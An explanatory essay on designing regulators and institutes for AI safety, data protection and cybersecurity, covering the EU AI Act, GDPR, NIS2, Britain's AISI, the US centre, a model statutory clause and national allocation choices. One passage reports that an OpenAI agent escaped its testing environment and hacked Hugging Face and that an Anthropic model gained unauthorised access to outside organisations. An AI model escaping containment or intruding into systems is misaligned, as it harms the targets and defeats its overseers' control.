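# Designing public bodies for AI safety, data protection and cybersecurity

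## What these public bodies do and how a policy becomes an enforced result

Governments oversee AI models, personal data and digital security through specialised public bodies. Some investigate companies and fine them, some test technology and advise ministers, and some run services, such as emergency help for a hospital whose computers criminals have locked. A body's name doesn't reliably show which of these it does. For example, the European Union's AI Office can fine AI developers, but Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, has no power to do so.

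### The laws behind the bodies

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, places duties on "high-risk" ones and requires chatbot makers to tell people they are talking to a machine. It also places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many systems. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems already on the market, handle most other enforcement.

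The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people rights over data about themselves and sets duties for the organisations that hold it. *Chapter VI* of the regulation, republished by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), requires every member state to have at least one independent data protection authority. A company that handles data across borders deals with the authority in the country of its main EU establishment, known as its lead authority.

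NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity law for critical services. According to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*, it covers 18 sectors, including hospitals, energy networks and public administration, and requires organisations in them to manage cyber risk and report incidents. The AI Act and the GDPR are EU regulations, which apply directly, but NIS2 is a directive, so each member state must pass its own law to carry it out.

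The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and now amends its own version, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*. Its main public body for advanced AI is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, handles major cyber incidents.

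In the United States, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, works with developers under voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general.) The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure. The Federal Trade Commission pursues misuse of personal data largely under general consumer protection law, and many states have their own privacy laws.

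### Three kinds of body

A regulator is a public body that can issue binding decisions, such as orders and fines, against those it oversees. It has only the powers its law gives it, and a court can overturn its decisions. A technical institute tests, researches and advises. It can tell a minister or a company that something is wrong, but it cannot compel either to act. FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, works this way when it studies data protection authorities and publishes the results.

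An operational agency delivers a service itself, such as responding to cyberattacks. It can have people working on a compromised network the same night. It cannot punish the network's owner for leaving it poorly secured unless the law also makes the agency a regulator.

| | AI | Data protection | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | AI Office (EU) | CNPD (Luxembourg) | National authorities that enforce NIS2 |
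| Technical institute | AISI (UK), CAISSI (US) | FRA (EU) | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Operational agency | Nearest case: the Commission's help service for companies applying the AI Act | No clear case; regulators take complaints themselves | CISA (US) |

Operational agencies exist mostly in cybersecurity, where the state can help a victim while the harm is still happening. In the other fields, regulators tend to do the service work. A data protection authority has to handle complaints free of charge, raise public awareness and advise parliament as well as enforce the law. The AI Office also combines service and enforcement. Latvijas Banka's *Single Information Platform to support AI Act implementation* lists both assistance to national authorities and sanctions among the office's tasks.

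Technical institutes depend heavily on companies' goodwill, which their publicity can obscure. AISI reports that it has access to leading models before release and a close view of how companies develop them. It has no power over these companies, and they may grant access more readily because it cannot fine them. But a developer can stop cooperating without breaking any order, and if the institute finds something alarming, someone else has to act on it.

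*Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) instead sorts possible AI institutions by purpose, into coordinators, analysers, developers and investigators, and treats geographical reach and capacity as separate choices. Purpose matters to a designer, but legal power is a better starting point because it determines whether a company has to answer to the body at all. Stix also argues that institutions are hard to change once they exist, which makes it important to choose the right kind at the start.

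### The chain from policy to result

After a law passes, a regulator still has to enforce it. In cybersecurity, for example, Legiscope's *NIS2 Enforcement Tracker 2026* (2026) treats national legislation, company registration, supervision and published decisions as separate events. The full sequence for a regulator in any of the three fields has nine steps.

1. Law. A parliament turns a policy into duties that somebody can breach. With an EU directive this has to happen twice, and the second round can fail. In July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court because, more than 20 months after the deadline, they had still not fully carried NIS2 into national law. The Dutch act was due to take effect that August, according to Passwork's *NIS2 compliance latest news* (2026). In France the National Assembly began to examine the bill only in November,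 as Marchive (2026), in *NIS 2 est enfin arrivé à l'Assemblée*, reported.

2. Mandate. A legal text or instruction gives a particular body its objectives, scope, duties and powers. The duties of general-purpose model providers began to apply in August 2025, yet Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later. National governments were slow as well. They had until August 2025 to name their AI authorities and contact points, and in March 2026 Marcelin found eight contact points out of 27 on the Commission's list.

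3. Money. The GDPR obliges each state to give its authority the resources it needs and a separate public budget. Such a clause does not guarantee the cash. FRA recalls that the Commission's first review of the GDPR, in 2020, found a significant increase in the authorities' work and uneven resources to do it with.

4. Staff. The body hires people who can understand what they are inspecting. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers were about to begin, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. AISI, which cannot compel anyone, reports more than 100 technical staff. One figure is for a single unit and the other for a whole institute's technical side, so the comparison is rough, but it does suggest that legal power and expertise can end up in different places.

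5. Information. Investigators obtain documents, logs or access to a system. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, recounts.

6. Finding. Staff compare the evidence with the legal duty and conclude whether the company breached it. The company normally has a chance to answer first. This is where technical knowledge has to become legal proof, and the two do not always fit: a worrying test result is not a breach unless some duty covers it.

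7. Binding decision. The regulator orders a change, bans a practice or imposes a fine. Under the GDPR an authority has ten such corrective powers, from a warning to a ban on using the data. The AI Office can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For the organisations that NIS2 classes as essential, McDermott's *Europe's Cybersecurity Puzzle* gives a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover.

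8. Appeal. The company can challenge the decision before a court, which may uphold, reduce or annul it. The GDPR requires an effective judicial remedy and due process, so a regulator has to build every case from the start as one that a judge may read.

9. Compliance. The company pays, changes what it does, and somebody checks that the change is real.

A policy can fail at many points before it becomes an enforced result, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a parliament bans the makers of sleep-tracking apps from selling their users' health data, but one company keeps selling it. If the ban covers only "medical records", the company may be within the law. If no statute names an authority, users have nowhere to send a complaint. An authority without a budget can do little more than acknowledge the complaint, and even a funded one needs engineers to read the database that would show the sales.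 The company may refuse to hand over the database, or investigators may obtain it but never finish the case. If they do finish, the head of the authority may send only a non-binding letter of advice. If the authority imposes a fine, a court may annul it because the company had no chance to reply, or the company may pay it out of a month's revenue and keep selling the data. In all these cases, users are no better protected than before the ban, and in most of them a larger maximum fine would have made no difference.

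The process does not have to reach the last link every time. Many companies comply before receiving a decision because they expect one, and governments do the same. The Record points out that member states facing EU penalties over late laws have generally passed the law while the case was pending, and the Commission then dropped the case. But the threat works only if the later links would work when needed.

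Recent attacks on supermarket cooling systems in France, Germany, Belgium and Sweden show how hard it can be to tell which link failed. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB*, a Turkish news agency report of 11 November 2026, gives an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of euros. In it, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, blames equipment that owners had needlessly connected to the internet, with weak passwords or old software. She told the European Parliament that fully transposing NIS2 and applying it effectively could have prevented some of the incidents or made them much less severe.

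That claim deserves some caution because it is about what would have happened and comes from an official who was asking the same parliament to strengthen ENISA. France did lack a national law, but the Commission's court cases did not include Germany, Belgium or Sweden. If weak enforcement played a part in those three countries, the problem probably arose after the national law was passed.

### What the three fields share and where they differ

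Technology in all three fields changes faster than legislation. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported ENISA's view that AI is reducing the time attackers need to exploit a weakness. The laws keep changing in response. In July 2026, before the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems had applied, an amendment postponed them to December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Commission proposed changes to NIS2 in January 2026, when several countries had not yet implemented the existing version. A new body should expect its mandate to change while it is still hiring.

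Companies also hold most of the information these bodies need. A developer knows how it trained a model and what its tests found, and a bank knows about an intrusion before any official does. The GDPR and the AI Act therefore give public bodies powers to obtain information, and NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to report incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes another route, a confidential tool that people who work with AI providers can use to report possible violations.

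The companies that matter most operate in many countries at once, and the EU assigns responsibility for supervising them differently in each field. One central enforcer oversees general-purpose AI models. National authorities oversee personal data, with one of them in the lead. Under NIS2, a company generally falls under the jurisdiction of the country where it is established, with exceptions for certain digital services.

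Public bodies in these fields have different purposes. Data protection law protects individual rights, so much of an authority's work consists of complaints from individuals, who are each entitled to be told about the progress and outcome of their complaint. Authorities handle a large number of cases, though the harm in any one may be small.

The Commission lists the dangers of the most advanced AI models as large-scale harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and manipulation, along with threats to fundamental rights. For the gravest of these, a regulator cannot wait for complaints, because the first incident might harm very many people. It has to judge from tests and company documents whether a kind of harm that has not yet happened is likely, and a year without incidents is weak evidence of whether its work made any difference.

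Cybersecurity bodies face active adversaries. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by executive vice-president Virkkunen on the Cybersecurity Package* that cyberattacks affect critical infrastructure in Europe every day. Supervisors can take months to decide on a fine, but a response team has only hours to act and needs victims to contact it. An organisation that fears a penalty may hesitate to do so, which is one reason why combining the regulator and the operational agency is a harder choice in cybersecurity than elsewhere.

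A single incident can involve AI safety, cybersecurity and data protection. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a rival AI platform, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The incidents were also cyber intrusions, and if a model reached personal data, a data protection authority would have questions too. Legal experts still dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

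## Writing the mandate

Legislators settled the wording of the EU AI Act in 2024, two years before the intrusion at Hugging Face, and whether the Act covers the intrusion depends on that wording. Drafters cannot foresee such cases, but they can decide who will judge them and by what standard. A mandate does this through six parts: the objective, the scope, the duties, the powers, a rule for conflicts between objectives, and a date for review. Each part depends on the ones before it, so it makes sense to write them in this order.

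### From objective to powers

A body's staff, and later a judge, look to its objective to determine what the body is for. A narrow objective is easier to measure and to defend in court, while a broad one lets the body act on dangers that nobody listed. Article 1 of the AI Act shows the drawback of a broad objective. Its purposes include promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, so officials can cite it either to delay a model or to let it through.

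A mandate's scope determines whom the body oversees. For AI, drafters can define scope by the size of the company, the computing power used to build a model or what the model can do. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft of June 2026, uses company size. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish assessments of their models' risks. This threshold would exempt small firms, but also a well-financed start-up with a powerful model and few customers.

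The AI Act uses a threshold based on computing power. It presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its strictest category if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate that number before release. The threshold will become outdated as companies learn to do more with less computing, so the Act sensibly lets the Commission change it without a new law. A test of capability would track the danger most closely, but someone would have to examine the model to find out whether the law applied to it.

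A mandate's scope also depends on when in a product's life the rules begin to apply. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or enters service. This exemption suits a university laboratory better than a company that uses its most capable model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report by British MPs, lists weak controls on training and internal use among ten gaps in UK law. Parliament's human rights committee has called for a still wider scope, with an oversight body that would regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

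A duty is something a body must do, whatever its head would prefer. Each duty protects people whom a busy office might otherwise ignore, but it also takes up staff time. The GDPR gives every data protection authority 22 tasks, but it sensibly limits the most demanding one by requiring an authority to investigate a complaint only "to the extent appropriate". The authority can therefore spend much less time on a trivial complaint than on a serious one. The companies a body regulates also need duties that it can enforce.

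Each duty should come with the power needed to carry it out. A body that has to assess models, for example, needs a way to get access to them. Article 92 of the AI Act does this well by letting the Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API lets one program use another.) Naming specific items leaves a company little room to dispute a request, and the general wording covers methods invented after the law passed. The British MPs' list of gaps is a useful checklist. It includes powers to obtain models, have outsiders verify safety claims, require incident reports and stop a deployment.

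### When objectives conflict

Most bodies have more than one objective, and if the mandate doesn't rank them, the staff will have to do so. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the single Information Commissioner with a board called the Information Commission, is a good test of how much ranking objectives helps.

The Act gives the regulator the principal objective of securing "an appropriate level of protection for personal data" and promoting public trust in how organisations use such data. A separate section lists matters to which it must "have regard" where it thinks them relevant, including the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, the fight against crime, national security and children's need for special protection. In English law, this means the regulator must consider each matter properly but may then give it little weight.

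Suppose a start-up wants to train a symptom-checking app on messages that patients sent to their doctors, and the patients never agreed to it. The market leader already has ten years of data from its own customers, so a refusal would protect the leader. The Commission has to consider innovation and competition, but the text, read literally, puts data protection first.

The difficulty is the word "appropriate", because the Commission must set the level of protection "having regard to the interests of data subjects, controllers and others". Controllers are the organisations that decide how to use the data, so the start-up's interests count when the Commission decides how much protection is appropriate, and again when it considers innovation. The Commission has therefore done much of the balancing before the ranking applies.

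There is a case for this, because a regulator hears from people whose data has been misused but rarely from would-be founders whose companies never opened. Strict consent rules can also favour large firms, which have direct contact with millions of customers. The Act did strengthen privacy in one respect. The Data Protection Act 2018 had nearly the same phrase about an appropriate level of protection, but it only required the regulator to have regard to it.

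Still, I read the wording as favouring companies in a dispute. A company can point out that a decision never mentions innovation, but a patient would struggle to prove that the Commission gave innovation too much weight. I can't predict outcomes from the text alone, because much depends on the Commission's habits and on the courts.

 

British banking law ranks objectives more firmly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, must promote competition "as a secondary objective" while advancing its main ones. Its officials can consider competition when choosing between safe options, but cannot accept a less safe option to promote it.

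### The review date

A review clause works best when it specifies the question reviewers must answer. Article 112 of the AI Act, for example, requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 "whether the AI Office has been given sufficient powers and competences". Its weakness is that the Commission will be judging itself, because the AI Office is part of the Commission.

Some legislators prefer a sunset clause, under which the law lapses unless parliament renews it. This forces a debate, but it also lets opponents close the body by doing nothing. For a regulator whose cases take years, a review is safer, because a company under investigation could otherwise wait for the end date.

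### AISI, a body without a statute

The British government wrote none of these parts into law for the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million, and later became the Frontier AI Taskforce. That November, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government turned it into AISI.

Ministers had created the institute without a statute, so Parliament had no vote when they changed its purpose. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained its new name, the AI Security Institute, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days after announcing it at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and Kyle pointed to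 other programmes in the department for work on bias. He also "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country and launched a team on criminal misuse.

AISI still cannot compel a company to do anything. The MPs' report calls its work invaluable but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

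Ministers sent mixed signals about changing this in the autumn of 2026. On 8 October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Four days later, Narayan promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026): "We will legislate wherever necessary." The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out a concrete but modest plan, under which the government would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services.

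In the same speech, Narayan recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833. Narayan argued that earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so Britain needed expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison also supports a statute for AISI, because the Factory Act of 1833 gave its four inspectors powers to enter mills and make binding rules, and AISI has no such powers.

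At the end of November, AISI's directors warned the prime minister that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they stressed their uncertainty (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The two passages that the prime minister read to MPs, reprinted in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), describe the risk and do not ask for new powers.

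Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The announcement included a promise to pass the cyber bill but no statute for AISI.

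### CAISSI and the bills that chase its name

The American centre has a similar history. The Biden administration founded it in the Commerce Department as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to mark a move away from safety and towards rapid growth, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

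Congress has struggled to keep up with the administration's renaming of the AI Safety Institute. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill* describes a Future of AI Innovation Act that would have authorised the institute. The committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* shows that the senators had to name CAISI instead when they reintroduced the bill. The administration has since changed the name again.

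The House Science Committee unanimously approved its own bill in June 2026. It would put the centre into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also cap the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap, then withdrew the amendment because the right number was not yet clear. If the bill became law with the wrong cap, the cap would stay in force until Congress amended it.

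Obernolte also included the centre in the wider Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under that draft, the commerce secretary would appoint the centre's director, and the centre's guidance for AI models would remain voluntary, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft would also override many state AI laws, so a dispute over states' rights could delay the centre's legal basis.

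Senators have proposed stronger powers. In July the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) announced a Secure AI Development Act, which would require testing of the most advanced models before deployment. A September measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). This would give the power to an existing regulator and could leave CAISSI as a technical institute. Senate negotiators were working on a legal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed principles for legislation that include a federal testing role (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

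After committee approval, the House bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these proposals that has not passed by then must start again.

### Acting on borrowed powers

A government that lacks a purpose-built power may use a law that legislators wrote for something else. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order had also disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model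 Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result was a licensing system in practice.

The episode shows why officials like borrowed powers. Congress had passed no law for stopping a dangerous model, and the department could act without one. But export law governs which foreigners may receive a technology and contains no standard for when a model is safe enough to release, so a developer cannot easily tell what it must fix. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions under it from the main statute on judicial review of federal agencies, which gives a company fewer grounds to challenge them. And once the government has made one company withdraw its models, other companies will find it harder to treat a government request as voluntary.

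Narayan tried something similar with copyright. According to Breese, the minister claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. Copyright owners generally enforce their rights through civil suits, so a developer who copies without permission risks being sued for infringement, which is not the same as a ban on training. The law's territorial reach is also limited. The picture agency Getty dropped its claim about training against Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

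### Whether to start with a statute

Speed is the best reason to start without a statutory mandate. Britain's AISI went from taskforce to institute in seven months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine a general-purpose model provider until August 2026. The comparison favours AISI because it gained no power to fine anyone, but it did get experts working while other governments were still drafting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

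An institute without a statute can also change direction quickly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry that checks AI systems, which would take it beyond its present remit. They think this needs a conscious political decision. It would not need a new Act, and neither did Kyle's criminal misuse team. But a minister can remove a subject from the remit as easily as add one.

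The argument that companies cooperate more readily with a body that cannot fine them has weakened. In September 2026 the White House asked leading labs to withhold new models from AISI, and it took 17 days to restore access. A British statute would have given companies that wanted to sell in Britain a legal obligation to weigh against the request, but it would not have removed the problem, since most leading developers are in the United States and China.

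The evidence on permanence is mixed. AISI has survived a change of governing party, and Burnham publicly credited Sunak with founding it. The American centre also survived, but by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A statute could have required the centre to publish and prevented a commerce secretary from renaming it, but could not have guaranteed the appointment of a good director.

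A government can establish an institute by statute without giving it the power to compel developers. The House Science bill would make CAISSI permanent, but that alone would not require a developer to hand over a model. A government in a hurry can reasonably start a technical institute by ministerial decision if it also sets a date for bringing a bill to parliament. The bill should come before other policies depend on the institute's access to models. It should specify the institute's objective, its duty to publish and some legal route to the models, and leave the research programme to the staff.

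### A model clause

The following clause is for the AI Authority of an imaginary country. Unlike AISI and CAISSI, the Authority is a regulator. Notes follow each part.

> (1) The Authority's principal objective is to prevent severe harm to people from advanced AI models.

The clause leaves out growth and the uptake of AI, which other parts of government can promote. The Act would have to define "severe harm", for example as mass casualties or the lasting failure of an essential service.

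> (2) This Act applies to any company that trains an advanced AI model in this country or offers one to users here. It covers all the company's advanced models from the start of training. A model is advanced if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The minister may change that figure with parliament's approval, after publishing the Authority's advice.

The Act applies to foreign developers that sell in the country. It covers models from the start of training, so it includes models that a company uses only internally and agents that escape from a test. Companies would resist this early coverage most strongly, because it applies to products that nobody can yet buy.

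> (3) A developer must reduce the risk of severe harm so far as is reasonably practicable, and must report a serious incident to the Authority within 72 hours. The Authority must investigate each report to the extent appropriate. It must publish its findings, except for details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret.

British workplace safety law has used the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" since 1974, so judges have long experience of it. The exceptions to publication are narrow because an embarrassed minister or company would otherwise try to widen them.

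> (4) The Authority may by written notice require a developer to provide information, give access to a model or correct a breach. It may fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover for a breach of this Act. It may suspend the training, use or release of a model if it has reasonable grounds to expect severe harm. It must give its reasons, and the suspension ends after 30 days unless a court extends it. A developer may appeal to the court against any notice, fine or suspension.

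This gives the government the power it lacked in June 2026, and requires that its use meet a standard, be supported by reasons and be reviewed by a judge. Thirty days may be too short for a difficult technical case, but the Authority can ask the court for more time.

> (5) If several measures would meet the principal objective equally well, the Authority must choose the one that least restricts innovation and competition.

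Officials may consider innovation here only when choosing between equally protective measures. In practice two measures are seldom equally protective, so officials will still have to use judgement and should explain how they used it in their published reasons.

> (6) Only an Act of parliament may change the Authority's name or objective. Within three years, a reviewer appointed by parliament must report on whether the Authority has enough powers and staff. The Authority continues unless parliament repeals this Act.

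The first sentence prevents changes like those made in London and Washington in 2025, which needed only a minister's announcement. Three years should give the Authority time to finish some cases. The reviewer would answer to parliament rather than to the department that funds the Authority.

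## Deciding which body does what

The Authority in the model clause would oversee only the developers of advanced models. Most AI products are more ordinary, and the companies that use them already answer to other regulators. For example, the banking supervisor, the labour inspectorate and the data protection authority could all claim responsibility for a program that ranks job applicants for a bank, or each could leave it to the others. A government should decide which regulator is responsible before the first complaint arrives.

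### Four options

A new specialist body, such as Spain's AI agency, works only on AI. Its staff can build up expertise that a general inspectorate would struggle to keep, and the public knows whom to blame if a harmful product stays on sale. However, inspectors who understand how a program ranks job applicants may know little about how banks hire, and older regulators will keep their own powers over those banks.

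A government can instead give new duties to an existing regulator, which already has lawyers, inspectors and experience in court. The Institut für Europäische Politik (2026), a Berlin research institute, explains that Germany did this to avoid duplication and to be ready quickly. AI can easily remain a sideline, because the regulator's managers made their careers in its older work and ministers will mostly judge them on that. Staff may also look for the kind of problem they know, such as a technical fault, and miss a program that works as designed but rejects older women.

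The case for dividing the work among sector regulators is that AI is often a new way of doing something they already regulate. A labour inspector, for example, can recognise unfair hiring and is already familiar to employers. But every regulator then needs its own AI experts, and products that fit no sector can be overlooked. Governments usually add a coordinator to deal with these problems, but a coordinator without binding powers can do little more than bring regulators together when they give a company conflicting instructions.

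The most ambitious choice is to merge several regulators into one. Britain did this for communications in 2003, when Ofcom replaced five bodies that had overseen broadcasting, telecoms and radio. After a merger, companies deal with one organisation, and a single board settles conflicts between, say, privacy and security. But a merger can occupy managers for years, and the board may settle in private conflicts that separate bodies would have argued about in public. In the EU, the GDPR requires data protection authorities to be completely independent, so legislators would have to give the whole merged body that status or separate its data protection staff from the rest.

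### The national choices under the AI Act

Every EU country must name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems before sale. Governments are otherwise fairly free to decide which body does what, and they have made different choices.

Ireland chose the sector model, which The Irish Times (2026) described as "spreading the burden widely". *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), written for the Irish parliament, lists 15 authorities, including the Central Bank, the Commission for Railway Regulation and two government ministers. Another list contains nine bodies that protect fundamental rights and can request documents about high-risk systems. Two bodies appear on both lists, so 22 have a role, not counting the coordinator.

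Some of these choices are easy to defend. The Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes, supervises AI at work, so it would get the hiring program. The plan that Mondaq summarises is harder to defend where it has the Health Service Executive (HSE) supervise certain high-risk AI in public health services and emergency triage. The HSE also runs public hospitals, so it could end up inspecting systems that its own staff chose.

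The coordinator is the AI Office of Ireland, which is separate from the Commission's AI Office. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) says the government wanted to build on the country's existing regulatory experience. The Irish office acts as the contact point for the EU and the public, helps authorities share information and supports their joint investigations. It also gives them access to technical experts. This may prove its most useful task, because the AI Act expects each authority to have people with a deep understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and a country of Ireland's size would struggle to find enough of them for 15 authorities.

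The Irish office has little power over the bodies it coordinates. The government's February 2026 plan would have made it a market surveillance authority, but the bill published in June did not. William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026) describes the office's remaining leverage as "coordinative, advisory, and reputational". The law firm also identifies a legal problem, because the AI Act requires a country's single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority.

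Parliament nevertheless passed the bill without amendment. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) reported that the government intended to designate the office by order instead. An order updating the list of authorities took effect on 31 July, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026). Designation could fix the legal problem, but it would not make the office a strong coordinator. Under the February plan, the office would have no sector of its own, and none of its functions in section 9 of the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) lets it overrule another authority.

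Irish authorities also have three procedures for imposing fines. Most authorities must refer a case to an independent adjudicator and then ask the High Court to confirm the fine. The Central Bank uses its existing procedure, and the consumer and competition regulator has a new one. Two companies that commit the same breach of the AI Act could therefore go through different proceedings because they work in different industries.

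Germany combined an existing regulator with sector supervision. The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways, took on its AI role on 29 July 2026, four days before the authorities' enforcement powers began (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It already had a help desk for companies. Financial and media authorities keep responsibility in their own sectors, and the Bundesnetzagentur takes every case for which the law names no more specific authority. This default rule is the best feature of the German design because it ensures that a new kind of product always has a supervisor.

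A company may have several supervisors. Taylor Wessing (2026) gives the example of a bank where BaFin, the financial supervisor, supervises the lending software and the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the human resources software. The bank needs to know which authority is responsible for which software, but a rejected job applicant does not, because the Bundesnetzagentur runs a central complaints office that forwards each complaint to the right authority.

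Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) notes that the German law contains no binding way to resolve conflicting interpretations between authorities, whereas under the GDPR the European Data Protection Board can settle disputes between national authorities. Suppose the bank wants to use applicants' ethnic origin to check whether its hiring program discriminates. The AI Act allows this only where strictly necessary. The Bundesnetzagentur might think the check is necessary, while a data protection authority, which keeps all its existing powers, might forbid it. A coordination centre inside the Bundesnetzagentur promotes a uniform reading of the law, but the bank may need a court to decide which authority it should follow.

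Germany's supervision of its public bodies looks weaker. Authorities in each federal state oversee the AI that the state's schools, police and courts use, and the law provides no fines against public bodies, whereas Ireland allows fines of up to €1 million.

Italy gave most AI supervision to its National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). Law 132 of 2025 makes the ACN both market surveillance authority and single point of contact, while the Agency for Digital Italy is the notifying authority and the financial supervisors remain responsible for their own sector. The ACN already enforced NIS2 and ran the national incident response team, so it understood how attackers get into computer systems. That knowledge helps when someone tampers with an AI product, but much less with a hiring program, which can be secure and still treat women unfairly.

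Data protection authorities thought they were better suited to the role than any of these bodies. In a July 2024 statement, the European Data Protection Board recommended them as market surveillance authorities for several kinds of high-risk AI, including systems used in policing, migration and justice. It argued that they were already independent and had experience judging how technology affects people's rights. It also argued that companies would deal with fewer regulators, since many high-risk systems use personal data.

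The AI Act reflects part of this claim. For high-risk AI in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes, a government must choose a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. Ireland chose its Data Protection Commission. Germany created a new independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur, which had three members under the draft law (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026). Simmons & Simmons report an argument that the AI Act only allows governments to choose an authority that already existed. If a court agreed, the chamber's decisions would lack a legal basis.

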